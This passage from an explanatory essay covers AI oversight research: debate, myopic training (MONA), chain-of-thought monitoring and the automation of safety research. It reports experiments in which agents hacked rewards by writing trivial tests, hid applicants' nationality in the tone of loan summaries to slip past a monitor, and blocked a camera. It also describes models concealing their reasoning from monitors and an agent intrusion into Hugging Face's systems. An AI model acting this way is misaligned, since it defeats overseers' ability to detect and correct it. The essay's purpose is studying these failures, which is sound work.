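Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversaw the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 72% chance each would have a combined chance of about 52%. Across a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they put the chance of success at 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The chance falls further as the gap grows. For comparison, they note that US rules for aircraft require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour of flight.

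The calculation assumes that the ratings keep changing along a straight line, that leaderboard votes measure general ability and that debaters oppose each other instead of colluding, so it should not be read as a forecast. But it gives developers a way to measure how fast oversight gets worse, which a single accuracy figure for one judge and one debater does not show.

Each way of imitating the gap between judge and debater leaves something out. A judge who cannot see a text lacks information, but understands a quotation from it as well as the debater does. A superhuman system might show a judge everything and still use ideas the judge could not follow. A weaker AI judge is closer to this situation because it reasons less well than the debater. But it usually has a similar design and training data, so it may share the debater's concepts and blind spots. In Google DeepMind's training experiment,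 the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. Human judges of a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. But if developers use each generation of AI to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues think they may, the experiment resembles the real situation fairly closely.

The choice of questions is a harder problem to avoid. Researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge, so they use questions that people or programs can already settle. But oversight is most needed on questions nobody can settle, where it may be much harder than in mathematics to tell a persuasive but empty argument from a sound one.

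The debaters are also poor stand-ins for a deceptive AI. Developers had trained the models in the 2024 experiments to be honest, which may have made them bad at defending falsehoods and made debate look safer than it is. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but during training Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal a model has already learned.

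Negative results with today's models may not carry over to better ones either, since human debaters helped judges in Michael's study but GPT-4 did not. A failure is more informative when researchers can identify its cause. For example, if a judge believes the longer argument or stops checking once a critic has spoken, a more capable debater would have at least as much reason to exploit that weakness.

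## What does myopic training add?

Myopic training removes an AI system's incentive to carry out schemes that would earn reward only several steps later, even if nobody can detect those schemes. Amplified oversight, by contrast, improves the training signal only where the judge, with whatever help the debaters give, notices that something is wrong. Judges in debate experiments still missed many errors, so developers may want a safeguard that works even when the judge misses a problem.

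Shah and colleagues describe myopic training as a complement to amplified oversight. They discuss it in one subsection of the 2025 plan, "Limited optimization", under safer design patterns. These are design choices that support the main safety methods but cannot make an AI system safe by themselves.

The same subsection covers some older ideas for making an agent optimise less. A *satisficer* takes the first action whose value exceeds some threshold, and a *quantilizer* picks at random from, say, the best 5% of actions. Both rest on the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not expect either to be worthwhile, because an agent that always holds back also plans worse when there is no danger. A third idea, *minimax regret*, trains the agent as if an adversary had chosen the conditions in which it has the most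 room to improve, so that it does not become overconfident about the world. In its pure form, this has drawbacks too. Shah and colleagues write that developers have not tested most of these methods in frontier AI systems, and call myopic training with approval feedback the "notable exception". That description is generous, because the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, on tasks with only two steps.

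### Schemes that take more than one step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, published the tests in *MONA* in January 2025, three months before the plan. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. *Multi-step* reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own program and then write a poor program that passes them.

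Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step schemes to be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. A long sequence can also lead to situations no person has seen before, where an overseer may be unable to tell whether a strange move is brilliant, like AlphaGo's Move 37, or exploits a mistake in the reward.

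In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the behaviour that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight tries to enlarge that area, while MONA leaves it unchanged and trains the agent so that it has no incentive to act outside the area.

### How MONA changes the objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for everything that follows from it. At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, it favours the action that leads to the largest expected value of

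$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the current step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent can therefore learn to accept a lower reward now if this makes a high reward possible later. Most of reinforcement learning's power comes from this, and so do multi-step schemes.

MONA drops all the later terms. It favours the action with the largest value of

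$$r^I_i+r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, if the task provides one, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, a rating of how much the step seems to improve the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimises each step only for its own reward and approval, but the overseer considers later steps when giving approval, so the agent can still learn to prepare for them. It learns this from the overseer's foresight instead of from the later results of its steps.

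In practice, a developer can keep a standard training algorithm and change only the data it receives:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the system records every step.
2. The overseer rates how useful each step looks, without taking into account what came of it.
3. The system cuts the record into separate episodes of one step each and adds the approval to any immediate reward.
4. The training algorithm updates the agent on these short episodes as if they were complete tasks.

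An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An agent first writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the first step is the overseer's approval of the tests, and its reward for the second is the share of those tests that the program passes. Later rewards count in full ($\gamma=1$). The last column shows how well the program does on good tests that the developers keep out of training.

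| Tests the agent writes | Approval of the tests | Share of own tests passed | Total | Share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because their total is higher, at 1.5 compared with 1.4. With MONA, only the approval counts in the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough tests, which get 0.8 compared with 0.5 for easy ones. In the second step it learns to pass as many of them as it can, which results in a lower total but a much better program.

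The overseer in this example did not have to realise that easy tests would make cheating possible. Shah and colleagues point out that such tests get a lower rating simply because they do not look very useful. If the overseer had given both sets 0.8, ordinary training would have favoured the easy tests even more strongly, by 1.8 to 1.4. MONA would have favoured neither, and the agent would probably have kept whatever habit it started with. If the overseer had preferred the easy tests and given them 0.9, MONA would have taught the agent to write them. So MONA removes one reason to cheat, but good behaviour still has to come from the overseer's approval or from what the model already does.

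Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence every later state and reward when it chooses an action, while an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the state and rewards of the current step. Those rewards include a person's approval of the step, so the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good to that person.

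### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where they expected multi-step cheating. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards, including a separate reward for the first step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could also reinforce the first.

**Writing tests and code.** The example above used this setup. Gemini 1.5 Flash learned from 649 short Python problems, and the researchers kept another 500 for evaluation. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but the researchers deliberately didn't have it rate how well the ten tests covered the problem. The rating counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room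 for improvement. They admit that this probably affected training in subtle ways.

For the first few hundred training steps, both agents got better at coding. After about 500, the agent with ordinary training was cheating heavily. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to programs that gave the same fixed answer to every input. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but it did worse on the hidden tests. The MONA agent sorted the list properly and kept improving throughout. The pattern held over ten runs of each method.

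Since coverage did not affect the rating, this experiment was closer to the tie in the invented example than to the case where the overseer prefers thorough tests. The MONA agent's good tests must come partly from the model's existing habits. The agent tried easy tests during training, but the method gave it no incentive to adopt them.

**Reviewing loans.** In the second setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, seeing only its own summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it. The researchers invented the data so that ignoring nationality had a cost. The "correct" decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, while the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer only 70% of the time. With a reward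 of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average an agent could reach without using nationality was

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4.$$

The agent with ordinary training scored well above this, close to perfect, and the monitor almost never penalised it. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One Welsh teacher had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. To confirm that the decisions depended on nationality, they swapped it throughout the data and left the correct answers unchanged. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4, the best score possible without using nationality.

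At first, the ordinary agent's trick worked on any reader, since a negative summary would lead another model to refuse the loan too. Later in training, the agent became better than a fixed copy of Gemini at reading its own signals. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the two steps had become coordinated, as their definition of multi-step hacking requires. They also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still concealed nationality, so the monitor's penalty cannot have taught it to.

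**Blocking a camera.** The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, which the camera would detect, ending the episode. But the agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could score more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. For instance, an honest solution that took 5 moves would earn 0.95, while a dishonest one that took 20 would earn 1.80.

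In this setting, the researchers varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a longer horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it did the task as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons it still did well without cheating. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe, but a developer would not usually know how many steps a possible scheme needs.

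In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped the behavior. This agent had already discovered how to cheat, so MONA can't have worked here merely by making that discovery less likely.

However, the approval in the grid was unrealistically good. The researchers computed it from an agent that already solved the task as intended, so their simulated overseer in effect had the right answer. The experiment provides good evidence about incentives but little evidence about whether real overseers can give useful approval.

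Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### An approval signal learned from examples

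*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, used the same grid but replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Heath first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for agents controlled by neural networks. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirmed the published result from the original data, without rerunning the full experiment.

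For the new part, Heath trained two simple classifiers on samples of behaviour. One predicted whether a move belonged to the intended solution, the other predicted whether it belonged to the cheating one, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. A longer run might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

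Heath's overseer also had the advantage of learning from examples labelled as cheating. Developers would lack such examples in the case MONA is meant for, because no one can label a scheme as cheating without recognising it.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

The overseer has to predict whether a step will help, rather than wait to see what happens, because approval that depends on the outcome brings back the incentive MONA removed. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications. They had a fixed model make a trial decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval of the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality, and the agent's own loan decisions came to depend on nationality too.

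Farquhar and colleagues set out a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. An overseer could approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is very safe, but it limits the agent to plans a person could carry out. They think it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, because people can recognise a good plan without being able to execute it, and the agent may work far faster than they do. At the unsafe end, the overseer lets the agent finish, observes the reward and gives that as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

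In an intermediate case, an overseer could consult a better forecaster, for example by opening a prediction market. The blog post counts this as a legitimate source of approval because the forecast comes before the outcome. The paper warns that traders who noticed the signal hidden in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward but have no reason to explain how the agent would get it. The overseer would then approve the scheme without understanding it. The overseer therefore has to understand why a step is supposed to help, as well as approve it before the outcome.

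### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed agents that work for approval. *Approval directed agents* starts from the worry that machines as clever as people might pursue goals of their own and shape the future as much as people do. Christiano suggested that the agent choose each action by how highly its overseer would rate it, whereas the usual response is to look for a goal that would be safe to pursue. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of $V(a)$, defined as the extent to which its operator would consider $a$ a good action "upon reflection". The operator then has to judge only the next action, whereas judging outcomes could mean evaluating the entire future. The 2025 plan's standard for oversight has a condition similar to "upon reflection", which is unlimited time to think.

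In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied the related problem of how to train an agent that can interfere with its own feedback. As in MONA, their agent maximised the approval of its next action and ignored later rewards. This alone was not enough, because an action could raise its own rating. They therefore had the agent choose two actions independently at each step, carry out one and receive feedback on the other.

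Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful action deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but the button adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary agent gets 10 for the button and 1 for the useful action, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent carries out each action half the time, and gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it carried out. The extra 10 points then arrive half the time, whichever action the feedback is about. The useful action averages $1+5=6$ and the button $0+5=5$, so the agent learns to prefer the useful action.

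Uesato and colleagues proved that this works if tampering changes the score of every action by the same amount, and their agents avoided tampering in a simulated 3D world where ordinary agents did not. The assumption fails in many realistic cases, such as when an agent persuades its overseer to like one particular plan, which raises the score of that plan alone. In the MONA experiments, the agent received feedback on the action it took, so MONA as tested lacks even this partial protection against tampering with the current rating.

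### What myopic training cannot do

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in some cases. The only reason it was not the best strategy in their experiment was that such programs are long and the reward penalised length. MONA also does not prevent sycophancy, since one flattering reply is a single step.

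Farquhar and colleagues argue that replacing multi-step cheating with single-step cheating is still progress, because a single action is easier to evaluate and can do less damage. This depends on what counts as a step. If a developer treated a week of an agent's work as one step, a whole scheme would fit inside it. They advise making each step as large as people can evaluate accurately, but small enough that no single step could be unacceptably dangerous. They do not know how short that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

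Short steps also make the agent depend more on the overseer's foresight, so it may never learn excellent plans that people do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably not have found Move 37. The loss need not always be large. They prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval is perfect, and that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the expert's own prospects determine the approval. But perfect approval would require an overseer who already knew the value of every move, and an agent that only matches the expert may fall far short of what ordinary training could achieve.

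An agent trained this way could still stumble into a long scheme if each step happened to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidental schemes much less dangerous than ones the training searches for. They also show that reward does not always rise as an agent looks further ahead. In a small example they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the better medium-term path leads to a disaster.

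In 2020, Richard Ngo raised the more worrying possibility that a capable model might plan ahead in its own reasoning even if training never rewarded this. It might also have acquired a goal that differs from its reward (goal misgeneralisation) and choose an action now that commits its future behaviour to that goal. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that this concern is reasonable, but reply that training gives the model no incentive to behave this way. That doesn't rule out a model with other useful traits doing it anyway. Like amplified oversight, MONA corrects what training rewards but leaves open how the model will generalise.

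Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because of its drawbacks. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, and that better monitoring should come first. Their argument for using MONA later is that training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. Suppose an agent trained to earn money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would give the agent no reason to learn this, because even an overseer who had never considered the danger would not see compressing the code as a useful step. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

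### Could debate supply the approval?

Debate and MONA fit together well in principle, because debate is meant to help a judge evaluate one output and MONA requires evaluating one step at a time. MONA does not address cheating within a single step, which debate could make harder. With MONA, the judge would not have to detect schemes that span many steps. Shah and colleagues expect that people could also approve good steps they would not have thought of themselves, such as a test that covers an important unusual case.

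Readers of the blog post described how the combination might work for an agent that reasons at length or operates a computer. One suggested showing a human rater the problem, the agent's work so far and two possible next steps. Because the record might be too long for the rater to read, two AI debaters would argue about which step is better. A debater might point out, for example, that an impressive-looking step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier. The rater would also mark down any step they could not follow, even a correct one. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, and its scores would serve as the approval. If the debaters and the judge were all copies of the agent, they might collude.

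Another reader objected that the agent would learn to produce actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. A respondent answered that the judge sees the history of the task and can correct a mistake at the next step. If the judge wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, it can then approve going back. The respondent also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, though not the final outcome, and thought that an ordinary human overseer, without debate, would probably be enough for agents weaker than people.

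The problem with prediction markets could also arise in a debate. If the debaters foresee that a step will lead to a high reward and persuade the judge only of that, the judge may approve a scheme without understanding it. To prevent this, the debate would have to be about why the step helps, and the opponent would need to gain by revealing the part of the plan that the judge would reject.

The published experiments test myopic training and debate only separately. Farquhar and colleagues used a single AI rater with no opponent. In Google DeepMind's 2026 debate training, the judge scored complete solutions to mathematics problems, so no early step could set up a later one. Testing the two methods together would require a longer task in which ordinary training leads to cheating, and a comparison between approval from a debate and approval from a single rater.

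## Can overseers read the model's reasons directly?

Reasoning models write down some of their reasons before they answer, and an overseer can read this chain of thought. Doing so has already exposed cheating that is hard to spot from a model's actions alone. But a model can leave out reasons that matter, so overseers may still need a second AI system to draw them out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought.

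### What the 2025 plan hoped for

Shah and colleagues list written reasoning among the safer design patterns, alongside myopic training. They advise developers to choose designs that let people follow the model's reasoning. This need not reduce performance, because models usually solve problems better when they reason in writing first.

DeepMind's main evidence came from OpenAI, where researchers used one language model to read another's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often wrote out explicit plans to subvert a coding task, such as "Let's hack". A monitor that read this reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions.

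The first of Shah and colleagues' two main worries was that the reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that the model reaches its answer in one way and writes down another. They did not know whether reinforcement learning on reasoning makes it more or less faithful. They still expected the text to be readable, since models learn from large amounts of human reasoning, and thought it could be useful for oversight without being entirely faithful.

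Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they argue that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The two positions are closer than they look, because Barez and colleagues want to know how the model arrived at its answer, while monitoring only requires the text to reveal a bad plan, which it can do even if it misstates the model's reasons.

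The second worry is encoded reasoning, or steganography, in which a model hides information inside ordinary-looking text. The agent in MONA's loan task did something like this through the tone of its summaries. Having another model reword the text can destroy a simple code, but Shah and colleagues say this is not enough when a model has a strong incentive to hide information.

They also warned that keeping reasoning readable might eventually limit a model's performance. A model might reason better by passing its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. Developers would then have to choose between a more capable system and one whose reasoning they could read.

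### Why models write hard reasoning down

Models have less freedom to fake their reasoning when they need it to solve the task. An explanation written after the fact can be false without affecting the answer. Notes for a long calculation have to contain the intermediate results, or the calculation fails.

Today's language models need a written chain of thought for long reasoning because of how they are designed. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. At the top, the model writes one token, a word or part of a word, and starts again at the bottom with that token added to the text. Results from the top can return to the bottom only through the written text, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought.

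*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why monitoring works. The other is that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. According to the paper, monitoring could stop working if the text drifts away from readable English, if training puts direct or indirect pressure on it, or if developers move the reasoning into the model's internal numbers.

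*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the first reason into a measurement. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest calculation a system can do between two points where people can read what it is doing. Only steps that have to wait for one another add to the length. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a computer that adds many pairs at once needs only ten rounds, so the depth is ten.

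For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens of text and $D$ numbers in each internal representation, the depth grows in proportion to at most

$$L(\log T+\log D).$$

The text length appears only inside a logarithm, so longer texts hardly increase the hidden reasoning. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of

$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T,$$

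or 11,662 steps at its maximum text length. Doubling the length would add just 20. These are tiny operations such as a single multiplication, so the figure does not mean that the model can have thousands of hidden thoughts.

Other designs allow much longer hidden calculations. In a recurrent network, each token's internal state feeds directly into the next, and the depth grows in proportion to $(L+T)\log D$. The text length is outside the logarithm, so a long text allows a long hidden calculation. A system with a permanent memory that people cannot read has no upper limit, because it could have built up the contents over any number of earlier steps. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some planning problems require more serial steps than a shallow network can do. A limit on depth should therefore make it harder to hide elaborate planning, which is the reasoning an overseer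 would most like to see.

The calculation depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They cite work by Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) as a stress test that looks for questions a reader can't answer from the text. Developers can also consider what training rewarded. If a model learned to write its reasoning by imitating people, the text will probably be readable, but this becomes less certain as developers train more heavily for correct answers.

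*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it over up to 48 steps, instead of writing one token at a time. If people can read the intermediate drafts, its depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they cannot, its depth is up to about 48 times as large, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

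### What Shah and Dragan ask of developers

In September 2026, Shah and Dragan argued for preserving readable reasoning in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind had just launched the institute, directed by Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, to publish essays on AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The essays express their authors' views, not Google's official position.

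Shah and Dragan argue that AI need not become less transparent. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate sobre la inteligencia*, they want developers and regulators to confront the trade-off as new designs make the most powerful models harder to monitor. The two options are to limit opaque serial depth or to require developers of less transparent systems to show that overseers can monitor them just as well.

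One advantage of a depth limit is that developers can check it early. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a stricter version that developers can work out before training starts, from the design, the training recipe and the intended use. It still counts text as readable after any normal form of later training, including reinforcement learning. This makes the measure easy to apply, but the measure would not change if training gradually made the text misleading. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that published an earlier version, therefore describes it as a complement to tests of monitorability, not a replacement.

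### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra thirteen days before the institute's launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, a passage The Stack quoted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The system card also bears on Korbak's second reason for optimism. OpenAI gave models more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether they could change their written reasoning when instructed to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens:

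| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools. Monitoring became even less effective when the researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitor.

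These results do not show that Astra routinely hides its intentions. OpenAI says that they come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence of encoded reasoning. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra could not yet consistently conceal its methods on harder problems, though it was improving. That fits the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy enough for the next to do without written steps. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

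A depth limit restricts how much a model can do between written steps, but it would not prevent every decline of this kind, because a more capable model may accomplish more within the same limit. OpenAI's researchers studied the models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed the loss of transparency to growing capability, design choices, training methods and pressure to save computation. Inc. Russia adds that in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading a monitor. The 60.9% figure is therefore a warning sign rather than a rate of deception.

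The same account describes a possible way to regain some transparency, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. But it also takes more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

Outsiders had trouble establishing how much Astra's design was to blame. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had reduced visibility into the model to make it more capable, but the company did not confirm this. Responding to concerns from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" and warned against a race towards models nobody can monitor. The Next Web (2026) noted that both men had signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), as had Dragan, Legg and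 Irving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a position paper that called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Redwood has since proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, using Google DeepMind's measure. That could settle a dispute about design, but not questions about the effects of training.

### Why not reward models for clean reasoning?

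If a monitor finds bad plans in a model's chain of thought, penalising the model for them during training may not remove them. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent earns 0.6 for an honest attempt and 1 for cheating on the tests. A monitor reads its reasoning and deducts 1 whenever it detects the cheating:

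| Behaviour | Reward before penalty | Chance of detection | Average after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes the plan down | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing the plan down | 1.0 | 10% | 0.9 |

The agent gains nothing by hiding its plan unless there is a penalty, in which case hidden cheating earns the most reward. If the agent learns to cheat this way every time, the share of attempts the monitor catches falls from 90% to 10%, and the developers may believe they have nearly solved the problem. Honesty would earn the most reward only if the monitor also caught more than 40% of the hidden cheating.

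OpenAI observed this effect when it penalised "bad thoughts". The penalty could improve results for a while, but it did not eliminate the misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. If the raw reasoning is unfit for users to see, a separate model can summarise it. Shah and colleagues similarly advise in the 2025 plan that monitoring a system during training is useful, but that developers may want to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

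Developers can still act on what they read. If the reasoning shows that an agent is exploiting a faulty test, they can fix the test. Even fixes like this can put some pressure on what the model writes, because a developer who keeps changing the training until the monitor finds nothing may end up selecting a model that writes nothing incriminating.

### What reading leaves for debate

Reading the chain of thought cannot simply replace debate, because amplified oversight is meant to supply a training signal and the chain of thought is most useful when developers do not train on it. A developer could combine the two by rewarding debaters for what they tell the judge and reserving their private reasoning for checks. Letting a debater quote its opponent's private reasoning would help the judge at first, but it would also reward the opponent for writing less of that reasoning down.

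Reading a model's reasoning requires no opponent and works outside training, so it can also help people reconstruct incidents. Greenblatt helped investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. He said the lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, treats such reading as one layer of defence among several in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and asks companies to publish tests of how well it works.

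Debate is meant to bring out reasons that a model does not volunteer. If a model drafts a contract containing a trap and does not mention the trap in its notes, an opponent can still win by pointing it out, provided the opponent finds the trap and the judge understands the objection. The judge can then check the contract itself, whether or not the notes were honest.

Both methods may miss some reasons. A model biased against some loan applicants might apply that bias in a brief calculation without writing anything down, and an opponent trained on the same data might share the bias. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability tools could check written reasoning against the computation that produced the answer. So far, even measuring whether the two agree is hard outside toy settings.

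## Can this plan supervise AI systems that do safety research?

Google DeepMind expects AI to eventually do most of the intellectual work in AI safety research, and wants people to be able to check that work. Nobody has yet shown that debate, or any other method in the 2025 plan, lets people check research whose quality is a matter of judgement. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, did well on safety problems that tests can score, but decisions about whether a new AI system is safe to use are much harder to score.

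### Automation as a means

If AI speeds up its own development, people who do all the safety research by hand will fall behind. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to take over safety work in stages. Researchers will first use AI tools to help with their existing work, then delegate increasingly complex research and engineering tasks to AI. Shah and colleagues think AI will eventually have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor" in the field for safety to keep up.

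Google DeepMind expects the transition to delegating research to AI systems to be riskier than the present, because it will speed up progress and leave people less time for each decision. People will need to verify the AI systems' research quickly, and amplified oversight is meant to help them judge it. Google DeepMind also wants to use interpretability, stress tests and safety cases. In a stress test, a separate team tries to prove an assumption wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

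Google DeepMind agrees with OpenAI that developers should automate alignment research when they can, but its plan treats automation as a way to speed up that research, not as the main aim. Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with the one that Jan Leike and two co-authors published for OpenAI in 2022, which focused on automating alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment programme set the more specific goal of building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then scaling it up with vast amounts of computing power.

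If AI turns out to be bad at safety research, or if people cannot tell whether it is good, a plan whose main product is an automated researcher would have little left. Google DeepMind's methods are meant to work for any task people struggle to judge, so they could still be useful for contracts or code. But the difference between the two plans shrinks as AI does more of the safety research. A developer that has handed nearly all its safety research to AI depends on that research being sound, whatever the developer's original aim was. Shah and colleagues leave much of this stage for later, and they acknowledge that their plan does not fully cover a future in which automated researchers develop and implement the safety measures.

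### Is it enough to test what the AI invents?

Shah and colleagues cite *Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) on verifying AI-produced research. The essay examines a tempting shortcut in which an AI system invents a new way of training safe models, and people accept the method if the models it produces pass their tests, without studying how the method works.

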